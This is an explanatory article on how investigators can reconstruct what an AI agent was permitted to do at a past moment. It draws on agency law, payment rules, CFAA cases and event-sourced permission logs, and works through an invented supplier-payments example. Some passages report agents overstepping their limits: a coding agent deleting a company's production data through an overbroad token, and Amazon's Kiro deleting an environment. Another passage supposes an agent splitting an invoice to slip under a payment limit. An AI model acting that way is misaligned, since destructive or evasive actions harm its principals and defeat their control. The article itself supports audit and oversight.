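# Reconstructing what an AI agent was permitted to do at a past moment

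## What it means to reconstruct an agent's authority at a past moment

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that acts in other systems on someone's behalf, such as by sending email, editing files, querying databases or paying invoices. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and whatever it may do on the principal's behalf is its authority. Principals can change this authority by raising limits, withdrawing permissions, approving exceptions or correcting earlier entries, sometimes within minutes of the agent acting. If someone later disputes an action, an investigator has to work out from the surviving records what the agent was permitted to do when it acted. That may differ from what it is permitted to do today and from what the permission system showed at the time. The verdict is "permitted", "not permitted" or, if the records support neither,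 "undetermined".

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". It listed auditability as a separate risk.

### How a tool call gets through

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by the fact that it acts on decisions the model makes while running. The model can only produce text, so the agent acts through tools. A tool is a function, often a wrapper around an existing programming interface, with a description of what it does and which inputs it takes. The model reads the descriptions and writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which might name a "pay" function and give a payee and an amount. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures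 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines tool calls broadly enough to include harmless lookups as well as payments and deletions.

The model's choice to make the call does not authorize it. The model proposes, as Surapani and colleagues put it, and the system around it must establish who is asking, decide whether to allow the call, enforce the decision and keep a record. The enforcement point is the component that lets the call through or blocks it. For an agent that pays suppliers, this is typically the payment gateway.

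The decision draws on several things, and each can change without the others:

- Grants. A grant is a recorded act that gives the agent a defined permission, such as paying approved suppliers up to a certain sum.
- Roles. Many organisations attach permissions to a role and then assign the role to the agent. Somebody who edits the role changes the agent's authority without touching the agent's own entry.
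- The policy version, meaning the exact text of the access rules in force at the time.
- Counters, such as how much of a monthly budget is already gone.
- Approvals, in which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive operation.

A valid credential is not enough to establish that an agent was permitted to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that another agent may already have spent the sum authorised for the task, an earlier attempt at the same purchase may have gone through, or the principal may have revoked the grant before it was due to expire. The credential can look the same in all of these situations.

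An investigator must also establish whose authority the agent was using. In delegation, a principal passes authority to an agent, or one agent passes it to another. South contrasts this with impersonation, where the agent acts as the user and services cannot tell the two apart. If the agent was impersonating the user, the investigator will find only the user's permissions on file, which are often far wider than the agent's job required.

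*Before the Tool Call* (2026) compresses the whole decision into one function:

authorise(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

The function takes the tool call T with its parameters and context, the agent's identity P together with its capabilities and limits, and the set of policy rules Π. It returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate) and a signed log entry L. The function contains no language model, so the same inputs always give the same decision. If the agent's identity record has expired or the policy is unavailable, the function denies the call.

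Determinism makes reconstruction feasible, because anyone who still has T, P and Π exactly as they stood can compute D again years later without rerunning the model. But P and Π keep changing, and the fields given for L are the agent, the tool, the parameters, the decision, a timestamp and a signature. An entry with only those fields shows that a payment went through but not which limit applied to it.

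### Four questions about one action

People in disputes about agents tend to confuse four questions: what the agent did, why it did it, what it was technically able to do, and what it was permitted to do. Answering each question requires different records.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a constructed example to distinguish what an agent did, what it could do, what it was permitted to do, and why it acted. A firm's document agent emails an attachment to a press address. Under the firm's policy, a signed-in person must first approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment. The mail gateway's delivery log, which the agent does not write, shows that the file went to that address. The agent's configuration shows that it could email any domain, although its task involved a single outside lawyer. The log of the authorisation server, the system that issues grants,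 contains none covering this email, so if that log is complete, the agent was not permitted to send it. As for why the agent sent it, its own log holds a confirmation from its chat window under a user's account, but even a full set of records would not establish what that user understood or intended.

Logs often fail to establish even the simplest of these, what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can recover what the agent did. A payment log without payees or amounts would have the same gap.

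"Why did the agent do this?" can mean why the agent chose the action or why the system allowed it, and only the second question concerns permission. A written trace of the model's reasoning, where one exists, helps explain the choice but is not evidence that permission was granted. Ordinary monitoring data does not answer the second question either. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, holds that execution logs are insufficient for reconstructing why an action was permitted or denied.

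In practice, the most damaging mistake is to confuse what an agent could do with what it was permitted to do. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a large part of the production data of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental management platform. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company had created the access token only to add and remove web domains through its hosting provider, Railway. The token also carried blanket authority over Railway's programming interface, including the command that deletes storage volumes, and the company says nothing warned it of this. The token was valid and allowed the agent to delete the data, but that does not establish that the agent was permitted to, since nobody at PocketOS had meant to grant that power. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that feasibility establishes that an action can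 execute, and "current consent establishes whether it should".

The same gap can occur even when the token is created carefully. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who allows an agent to send one summary, only to Alice. The structured policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that reads only "may send mail". The mail service properly validates the credential and would also deliver to Bob.

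### Why today's permission table cannot answer for last March

An ordinary permission table cannot show what an agent was permitted to do at a past date, because it holds one value per entry and each edit replaces the last. If the limit today is £5,000, the table does not show whether it was £5,000 or £10,000 in March, or whether someone raised it for an afternoon and then restored it. An agent whose entry has since disappeared may have had wide authority when it acted.

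Keeping the old limits would still not be enough, because the decision also depended on the role, the policy text, the list of approved suppliers and the budget counter, all of which have since changed. The enforcement point may have been using a copy that was already out of date. Somebody may also have corrected an entry since then, so that the record for March no longer matches what it showed at the time.

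An agent's permissions can change in ordinary use. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the commercial agents let users modify their policies over time, an option the research proposals largely overlook. What an agent was permitted to do at a past moment therefore depends on which modifications had been made by then.

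Payment logs alone are not enough to reconstruct an agent's authority. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that traditional logs typically capture an event such as "payment executed" without clearly linking it to the approvals or delegation behind it. They propose treating authorisation as a "time-evolving state" and recording each transition. This is similar to event sourcing, in which a system permanently stores every change and replays the changes to compute the state at any time. The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing, and its record formats are placeholders.

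Having plenty of logs can even mislead people by making them feel they already have the answer. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 synthetic cases, each with a bundle of agent records, a target decision and a question about it, and degrades the records in eight set ways. A rule that treated the presence of a trace as sufficient evidence overclaimed in 75% of the cases, and a rule that did the same with a ledger overclaimed in 50%. A scorer that checked each property separately (who acted, under what authority, against which policy) never overclaimed, though its average accuracy was only 56.25%. The percentages depend on how Solozobov chose to degrade the records and shouldn't be read as failure rates in real firms.

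*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on state carried over from earlier sessions, including permissions, found very little work on this specific problem. The literature it reviewed has mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but "almost none" to revoke them dynamically, let them expire with age, or audit whether an authority in force at the time permitted an action. Of the 435 works coded for the survey, 72 dealt with authority and 88 with audit, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information.

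Ding and colleagues call their collection a scoped map rather than a census, and the counts are estimates. They tested their finding with fifteen further rounds of searching, aimed at governance, rollback, databases and similar topics. These made the collection more than four times larger and raised the governance share from about a sixth to about a third, after which the returns shrank. The finding is therefore less likely to be purely an artefact of the search. But the sources are research papers, so the survey offers little evidence about what a bank may have built in-house. The survey also describes several 2026 systems that recheck a permission at the moment of execution and block the call if it has lapsed. These checks prevent bad actions, but they help a later investigator only if someone kept their inputs.

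### Permitted and still harmful

A finding that the agent was permitted to act does not show that the action was appropriate. An agent with a £10,000 limit that pays a fraudulent £9,000 invoice from an approved supplier has stayed within its authority, but the money is lost. Surapani and colleagues point out more generally that a well-identified agent can still misuse valid authority when the delegation is too broad. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not solve alignment, the problem of getting the model behind the agent to pursue what its principal wants.

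Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a December 2025 incident in which engineers had Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes, and it reportedly determined that it needed to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon called this user error, saying the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". It also said publicly that the event was extremely limited and affected one service, and that its safeguards now include mandatory peer review for production access. By Amazon's account, the access controls worked as configured. Reconstructing their settings would show that the system allowed the deletion, but not whether the deletion was a good idea or whether anyone at Amazon had wanted the agent to have that power.

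### The running case

The following sections use the same invented example. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the amounts of two payments are in dispute.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 March 2026, 09:00:00 | The payments agent may pay approved suppliers up to £10,000 a payment. |
| 14:00:00 | The treasurer signs a form cutting the limit to £5,000. |
| 14:07:30 | The agent pays £8,000 (payment A). |
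| 14:10:00 | The payment gateway fetches a copy of the permissions, which it refreshes every five minutes. |
| 14:12:00 | A clerk enters the cut in the permissions database as effective from 14:00:00. |
| 14:12:20 | The agent pays £7,000 (payment B). The gateway is still using the copy from 14:10:00. |
| 4 March 2026, 10:00:00 | A check shows that the effective time on the form was 15:00:00, and staff enter a correction. |

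Payment A is above the new limit and below the old one. When it went out, the treasurer had signed the form but nobody had entered the cut anywhere, which raises the question of whether a signature binds an agent that has no way of finding out about it. The clerk then entered the cut with a start time before the payment, and the next day's correction moved the start to after it. An investigator looking up the limit for 14:07:30 would have found the old limit at 14:10:00, the new one that evening, and the old one again at noon the next day. Deciding which lookup counts requires separating when a permission applied from when somebody recorded it.

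Payment B is difficult to reconstruct for different reasons. When it was made, the database held one limit and the gateway's copy held another. The clerk's entry and the payment are only twenty seconds apart, and their timestamps may come from different clocks. If the clocks disagree by half a minute, the timestamps don't establish which event came first. People have already misread the form once and could misread it again. The database may also contain only the corrected entry, not the clerk's original.

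If all of that is true and the gateway did exactly what its operators designed it to do with the copy it had, was payment B permitted, or does that only show that the operators weren't at fault?

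## Decide which kind of permission, and whose moment, is in question

Payment B was permitted in some senses and not in others, so an investigator has to find out which sense matters in the dispute. The gateway correctly applied the limit in its copy, which is a good answer if the company is complaining to the firm that supplied the gateway. That fact doesn't help much if the company wants its money back from the bank, or if an auditor wants to know whether the agent kept to the treasurer's decision.

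### Four readings of "permitted"

"Permitted" can refer to what the principal granted, what the database recorded, what the enforcement point applied, or what the agent believed it was allowed to do. These four usually match, but they differed at 14:12:20, when the agent made payment B.

The corrected start time for the cut was 15:00, so the company's grant was still £10,000 and covered the £7,000 payment. The database showed £5,000 and the gateway's copy showed £10,000. The limit the agent believed it had is unknown. Its instructions may have given a figure of £10,000 or no figure, or it may have looked up the limit just before paying. Only the text the model received that afternoon would show which of these happened.

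The other three readings are supposed to reflect the principal's grant, but the grant may exist only on paper or in somebody's head. A database entry is someone's report of the grant, which can be wrong or omit who initiated it. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives the example of Alice, who gives Carol access to a file at Bob's request. The log shows that Alice made the change but not that Bob requested it. If Carol then misuses the file, Alice has only her memory to link Carol's access to Bob.

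The permission applied at the enforcement point is the easiest to recover and often the least informative. If a gateway works properly, every payment it lets through is within the limit it is applying, so checking payments against that limit can reveal a malfunction but not whether the limit was outdated.

The agent's understanding of its limits can also differ from the limits that bind it. Bucci and colleagues observe that agents loosely interpret instructions, especially restrictions, and want enforced policy kept separate from the prompt. If the company had put a £5,000 limit only in the agent's prompt, the agent could have broken that instruction without the gateway refusing a payment.

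### Actual authority depends on what has reached the agent

Courts have long had to choose among these readings in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, because employers change their minds while their employees are away on business. The standard US summary of that law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it, though they don't have to.

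Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the action taken. That belief must rest on what the principal has said or done towards the agent, so wishful thinking and rumours from third parties do not count. H2O's *Actual Authority*, part of an open legal casebook, tells students to check whether the belief is reasonable and whether it comes from the principal.

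Section 2.02 extends authority to acts that the agent reasonably understands the principal's instructions to imply, given the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. H2O contrasts a mechanic's choice of socket for a brake repair with a decision to open a laboratory for new braking technology. The payments agent may therefore exceed its authority even if it keeps each payment under the limit. If the limit were £10,000 and the agent split a £12,000 invoice into two payments of £6,000, the gateway would pass both, but a human employee who did the same would struggle to argue that the treasurer wanted it.

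A principal can revoke actual authority, but under section 3.10 the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. An agent has notice of a fact if it knows the fact, has reason to know it, or a notification of it has properly arrived.

Suppose a human clerk had sent payment A and the form really had cut the limit starting at 14:00. The clerk would still have had actual authority at 14:07:30, because nobody had told the clerk about the treasurer's decision. Backdating the entry to 14:00 could not change what the clerk had reasonably believed. Under this rule, it doesn't matter for payment A whether the form said 14:00 or 15:00.

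For payment B, the investigator would need to know whether, in the twenty seconds before paying, the clerk had seen the new database entry or should have looked. A clerk who had seen the entry would probably have lacked actual authority, even though the entry was a mistake and the treasurer's cut had not yet begun.

### Apparent authority depends on what has reached the other side

A supplier usually cannot know what a company has told its own agent. Agency law protects the supplier through apparent authority. H2O explains that this, like actual authority, requires a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but the belief is the third party's. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, ending only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

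Suppose the company had for months honoured its agent's orders of up to £10,000 with a supplier. If the agent agreed a £7,000 order at 14:12:20 and the supplier had not heard that the agent's limit had been cut, the supplier could probably hold the company to the order. The supplier's position would be just as strong if the treasurer's form, the database and the gateway had all shown a limit of £5,000.

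The belief must come from the principal's conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. The instruction also requires the other side to have relied on the principal's conduct reasonably and to its own detriment. An AI agent therefore gains no authority by telling a supplier, in a fluent and confident email, that it can commit £50,000. The investigator should look for what the company told or showed the supplier, and when.

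### Software is not a legal person

These rules presuppose that the agent is a person. Section 3.05 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* provides that "any person" may ordinarily be empowered to affect another's legal relations, and software is not a person. The Restatement's commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A uniform act on computer transactions uses the term "electronic agent", which Kleinberger's textbook treatment (2011) calls oxymoronic from an agency-law perspective. Bucci and colleagues similarly argue, from an engineering perspective, that an agent that may exist for only seconds can never be the responsible party, so responsibility has to lie with whoever gave it the task, or perhaps with the providers of the model and tools.

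If the payments agent is an instrument, the company itself made both payments, and outsiders need not ask whether the agent had authority. A treasurer who signs a form but leaves the setting unchanged is like someone who decides to stop a machine but leaves it running. Courts may well take this view in disputes with outsiders, but a company and its software supplier who have agreed that the agent will stay "within its authority" still have to decide when the cut took effect.

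They could apply the notice rule by analogy, but they would have to say which event counts as notice. The cut reached the database at 14:12:00 and, on the normal schedule, would have reached the gateway at about 14:15:00. It might have reached the text the model reads at some other time, or never. Its arrival in that text would be most like telling a human employee, but a model may read a restriction and still not follow it.

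For a payment limit, the gateway's refresh seems the better choice, because the system can't act on the cut until then. The company would bear the risk of payments made during the delay. Choosing the database entry would put that risk on whoever runs the gateway and give them a reason to shorten the delay. Agency law doesn't settle the choice, so a contract for an agent's services should name the event, however the engineers handle late revocations.

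### Payment rules look to what the bank has been told

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. However, if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer has told the bank that they are no longer authorised.

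The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the authority given. A consumer who lends a relative a debit card for groceries therefore can't recover the price of a television the relative bought from the bank by proving that the permission covered only groceries. That limit may matter a great deal between the relatives, but the consumer's dispute with the bank depends on the record of what the consumer told the bank and when.

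Regulation E's definition of a person includes organisations but not software. On one view, a consumer whose AI agent makes a transfer has initiated it personally, using a tool, so the transfer was never unauthorised. On another, the company that runs the agent initiated it using access the consumer had given it, and Regulation E excludes such transfers from its definition of unauthorised transfers. On either view, the consumer probably bears the loss until they tell the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised. The exclusion does not apply to someone who obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery.

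Regulation E covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes. For a US business, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies agency law and any security procedure the customer and the bank have agreed on. The bank need not follow a customer's restriction if it arrives too late for the bank to act on it before accepting the payment order.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with their bank or other payment provider. The payer can withdraw consent until the order becomes irrevocable, ordinarily when their provider receives it. For direct debits and payments set for a future date, the payer generally has until the end of the business day before the agreed date. If the payer uses a payment initiation service, which places the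 order with the bank on their behalf, the order becomes irrevocable once they have consented to the service initiating it. If the payer withdraws consent to a series, later payments in it are unauthorised.

The treasurer's form had no effect under these rules because nobody sent it to the bank. If the company had set up the agent's access in the agreed way, the bank had consent for both payments. Any company larger than a micro-enterprise can agree with its bank that the withdrawal and revocation rules won't apply, so the investigator should read the bank contract before relying on the regulations.

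The meaning of consent is less clear when a consumer gives an AI agent a budget. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the UK law firm Pinsent Masons, takes the case of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user has not specifically authorised any one purchase, so it is hard to say which purchases are unauthorised. This matters because the bank generally has to prove that a disputed consumer payment was authorised.

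Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators may split authorisation into two stages, establishing first whether the user gave the agent the budget and then whether each purchase fell within it. An investigator would then need records from both moments. The firm also expects changes to the UK's customer authentication rules, which require two of three things: something the customer knows, something they possess and something they are. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, so it might carry a token that the user has limited by time and scope.

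These are proposals. Senior figures at the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England have discussed agents in recent speeches, but they have not yet produced new payment rules. Bank deputy governor Sarah Breeden named consent for multiple transactions among the biggest issues. One of the firm's ideas would also affect apparent authority. If retailers had to check an agent's credentials before a sale, a retailer that skipped the check would find it harder to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

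### When a website withdraws permission the user still gives

An agent that works through someone else's website may need the website's permission as well as its principal's, and the two can end at different times. The leading US case is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as Facebook v. Power Ventures. When Facebook users clicked a "Yes, I do!" button in a Power Ventures promotion, Power caused invitations and messages to go out to their friends. On 1 December 2008 Facebook demanded by letter that Power stop, and then blocked its internet addresses. Power worked around the blocks and continued.

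Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had at least arguable permission before it received the letter, because users had consented, but had none afterwards, even though the users' consent had not changed. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but turns up at the bank with a shotgun. That person needs the bank's permission as well as the friend's. The court told the district court to calculate damages only for the period after Power received the letter.

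The ruling also limited what counts as withdrawing permission. Violating a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for CFAA liability, and neither is bypassing an IP address block. A blocked user may never notice the block, or may assume that a roommate or co-worker on the same address caused it. But Facebook had sent Power an individual letter, and Power's emails showed that it had understood. To date the withdrawal under this rule, an investigator needs evidence that the notice arrived, which a list of blocked addresses doesn't provide.

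In Amazon v. Perplexity, a company also carried on after a platform objected, but the case has gone differently. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for users, and Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The court found that Perplexity's access probably broke the law because Amazon had not authorised it, regardless of what users had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and vacated it on 4 August.

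The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is a tool. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the judges had focused on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon, Amazon's refusal did not make Perplexity liable under the CFAA.

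Ropes & Gray warns that the result might be different if the AI company's servers contact the website directly. An investigator therefore has to establish which machine sent the requests, in the version of the product running that day, before deciding whose permission mattered.

McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court ruled only on "access" under the CFAA, on the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where this leaves users, since the court noted that Amazon can still regulate their access through its terms of service.

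Amazon has since turned to those terms. The appeals court left the August ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon began blocking Muse, a Meta assistant, on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

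Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store began to see a popup warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. In such a contract dispute, an investigator would need the version of the terms the customer had accepted by the day of the purchase. The popup may also be evidence of notice, although a customer who has left the shopping to an assistant may not be watching the screen.

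*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a compromise: a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards, such as explicit user authorisation and auditability. The platform could still refuse agents that failed them. The paper is an economic model with illustrative simulations, so it does not describe current law. If legislators adopted the idea, an investigator would have to check whether the agent was certified as meeting the standards at the time, and a platform's letter alone would no longer end a certified agent's access.

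### Which reading decides payments A and B

The table applies if the treasurer's form lowered the limit starting at 15:00, nobody told the bank or the suppliers about the change, and no contract changes the usual rules.

| Dispute | What decides it | Moment that counts | Payment A | Payment B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An auditor checks the payment against the treasurer's decision | What the principal granted | When the agent paid, using the start time on the form | Permitted | Permitted |
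| An auditor checks the payment against the limit on file | What the database recorded | When the agent paid, before any correction | Permitted | Not permitted |
| The company blames the gateway's supplier | What the gateway applied | When the gateway checked the payment | Permitted | Permitted, if a five-minute delay was part of the agreed design |
| The parties apply the agency-law notice rule by analogy | What the agent had reason to believe from what had reached it | When the agent paid | Permitted | Undetermined without the text the model received |
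| A supplier holds the company to a price the agent agreed | What the company led the supplier to believe | When the agent agreed the price | Company probably bound | Company probably bound |
| The company asks its bank for a refund | Consent given to the bank in the agreed form | When the bank received the order | Authorised | Authorised |
| A supplier's website objects to the agent using it | The website's own permission | When notice arrived, or when the relevant terms took effect | Does not arise, as no website objected | Does not arise, as no website objected |

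## Record every permission change and tie each action to its grant

Judging payments A and B requires knowing the limits in force at particular moments on 3 March, and event sourcing preserves them. It works much like a ledger, in which accountants leave a wrong entry in place, add another that reverses it, and compute the balance from all the entries.

### How replay recovers an old limit

An event-sourced permission system writes each change to an append-only log, where software can add entries but can't edit or delete them. Each entry, or event, describes one thing that happened and is numbered by its position in the log. Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026) presents ActiveGraph, open-source software for running agents, in which each event also records who produced it, when, and which earlier event caused it. In a permission log, the last field could link a lowered limit to the incident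 that prompted it.

Six types of event cover most changes to an agent's authority:

| Event | What it must contain | Effect on the agent's authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted | Agent, person granting, permitted action, limits, expiry date | Adds a grant |
| Narrowed | Grant, new limit | Replaces the old limit |
| Delegated | Original grant, receiving agent, terms | Adds a grant linked to the original |
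| Revoked | Grant, person revoking | Ends the grant |
| Policy replaced | New policy version | Changes the rules for later decisions |
| Budget consumed | Grant, amount | Reduces what is left to spend |

To find what an agent was permitted to do at a given moment, a program starts from an empty state and applies the logged events in order up to that moment. Programmers call this a fold. To avoid starting from the first event every time, the system can save a snapshot, which is a copy of the state at one position in the log, and replay only the events after it.

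```
apply(state, event):
    granted:          add event.grant to state.grants
    narrowed:         state.grants[event.grant_id].limit = event.new_limit
    delegated:        add event.new_grant, with parent = event.grant_id
    revoked:          end event.grant_id and all grants below it
    policy replaced:  state.policy = event.policy_version
    budget consumed:  state.spent[event.grant_id] += event.amount

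authority_at(position):
    snapshot = latest snapshot at or before position
    state = copy of snapshot.state
    for each event after snapshot.position, up to position:
        apply(state, event)
    return state
```

Each company can choose its own rules in `apply`. This version ends every sub-agent's grant when the original grant ends, but a company that wanted sub-agents to finish their work would write that line differently. If a grant states its end date, its expiry needs no separate event, but the program must then compare that date with the moment under investigation, not with today's date.

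In the running case, the £10,000 grant would be event 1, payment A event 2, the clerk's entry event 3 and payment B event 4. Replaying event 1 gives a limit of £10,000 for payment A. Replaying events 1 to 3 gives £5,000 for payment B, which is the limit the database recorded. The gateway was using the copy from 14:10:00, when the log ended at event 2. If it had written "position 2" beside its decision, an investigator could replay the log to that position and recover the £10,000 limit the gateway applied. The investigator could then use one log to establish what was permitted under two of the four readings of the word, without comparing the gateway's clock with the database's.

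Replay can't recover the treasurer's signature at 14:00:00, because nobody entered it until 14:12:00. The correction on 4 March would become event 5 and leave event 3 unchanged, but the fold above can't apply a change to an earlier period.

### Agents that run from their logs

Several designs from 2026 derive the agent's whole state from the log. In ActiveGraph, a change to the agent's rules is an event like any other. In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three companies as possible investments, producing 671 events, including the results of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The demonstration uses recorded responses, so running it twice produces identical logs.

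ActiveGraph can also fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing from there with something changed. An investigator could do the same with the payments log, inserting the £5,000 limit before the 14:10:00 refresh and rerunning the gateway's check on payment B. If the check blocked the payment this time, it originally went through because the limit was entered too late.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon whose log contains grant and budget changes alongside messages and tool calls. Only the software around the agent can write to the log, and it records each action before starting it. If the system crashes after a payment but before recording the result, someone still has to ask the bank what happened. When an agent retires, L3M deletes its current grant but keeps the log and a separate ledger of every grant issued.

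L3M's developers have proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that when a parent agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent's grant never exceeds the parent's. A later grant is limited only by the authority of whoever issues it, so an investigator can't work out a sub-agent's authority from the original grant and has to follow the recorded chain.

In dos Santos Filho's *ESAA* (2026), agents can only propose changes. A conventional program checks each proposal, adds it to the log and makes the change. To verify the result, it replays the log and compares the hashes of the outcome and the stored state. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash.

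In one test, four models worked on a clinical dashboard, and the log recorded 86 events in about fifteen hours. All of them concerned the progress of the work, such as an agent claiming or completing a task, and none was a permission change. Dos Santos Filho had also reduced the types of event from 15 in an earlier project to 5, so readers have to infer steps such as file writes from the sequence of events. That may be fine for tracking a project, but the log has no direct record of a file write if one is disputed.

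A company could therefore adopt one of these designs and still have no history of its agent's permissions. If treasury staff set the limits in a separate database, that database needs an event log too.

### What breaks a replay

Replay gives the right answer only if everything that affected the decision is available in its old form. The payments agent is allowed to pay approved suppliers, but that list is probably kept in the purchasing department's system. If purchasing staff removed a supplier in May, an investigator replaying the permission log in June would combine March's limit with June's list. Roles, groups and document labels have the same problem. An agent with permission to read "internal" files may have opened one that somebody later relabelled "confidential".

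Outside data, such as sanctions lists and exchange rates, can change without anyone in the company doing anything. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for agents, includes an optional entry for sanctions checks that records the provider, time, result and list version. The same approach would work for the supplier list. Even L3M has a gap of this kind. It adds short notes to each request depending on which model will receive it but doesn't log them, so reproducing a request exactly requires finding the notes in use at the time.

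The software that evaluates the rules can change too. Suppose the gateway's March version allowed a payment of exactly £10,000 under a rule reading "up to £10,000", and a later version blocks it. Replaying March's events through the later version would then give the wrong answer, even under the same policy. Changes to the event format cause similar trouble, for instance if old entries have no currency field because the company once paid only in pounds. ActiveGraph has tools for converting old events, but Nakajima calls this "a real operational burden". The safest course is to record the software version with each decision and keep old versions working.

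Code that reads the computer's clock or picks a random number also gives different results on replay. ActiveGraph requires its components to take the time from the recorded event, but doesn't check in advance that they do.

A language model can also answer the same question differently the next time. *Before the Tool Call* avoids this by keeping models out of the authorisation decision, but in L3M a second model reviews risky actions, and its judgement affects what happens next. A replay has to reuse the reviewer's original answer. ActiveGraph reuses model responses by storing each one under a hash of the full request.

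ActiveGraph's default replay mode is wrong for an investigation. It calls the model again whenever a request no longer matches a stored one, so a new response could replace an approval given in March in the replay. Strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the log. A successful strict replay shows that the log and the code agree, but both could still omit something that mattered, such as the treasurer's form.

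### Storing the authority used for each decision

A company can avoid many of these problems by storing a decision snapshot with each action. The snapshot records the enforcement point's decision and the facts it used, including the limit, policy version and remaining budget. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which describes an architecture for controlling agents, provides a good test for such records. For every action, an auditor should be able to determine which constraints applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and how the system responded.

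Decision snapshots survive changes to the software and to outside data because nobody has to recompute anything. But a snapshot for payment B would show only that the gateway applied a £10,000 limit, not that the database already held £5,000 or who had entered it. A payment that bypassed the gateway would have no snapshot at all, whereas replay can give the limit at any moment, even if the system made no decision then.

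An investigator with both records can compare the snapshot with the replay. For payment A, both would show a limit of £10,000. For payment B, the snapshot would show £10,000 and the replay £5,000, which means the problem arose between the database and the gateway, and the gateway's arithmetic was correct. Kühlewind and Birkholz include both kinds of record in their architecture. Each action record contains the scope and expiry of the permission behind the action, and a separate record of each permission change contains the old state, the new state and the trigger, such as a user's approval.

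A company should keep both the event log and decision snapshots when an agent moves money, the enforcement point works from a copy, or the rules depend on outside data. For an agent that only looks things up under rules that rarely change, the event log is probably enough, provided each action is recorded with its log position. A company using another firm's service may get only decision snapshots, because the other firm won't share its log.

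Sharif's first version of the format accepted logs written entirely after the event, which couldn't show that any check took place before the action. The revised version requires the record to exist beforehand when the system refuses an agent's decision or delegation, or refers a decision to a human or a higher-authority agent. A refused tool call may generally still be logged afterwards. For systems that are high-risk under EU law, the revised version also requires a record of the authorisation decision before any action that moves money, and another record of the outcome afterwards.

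### Storage costs and requests for erasure

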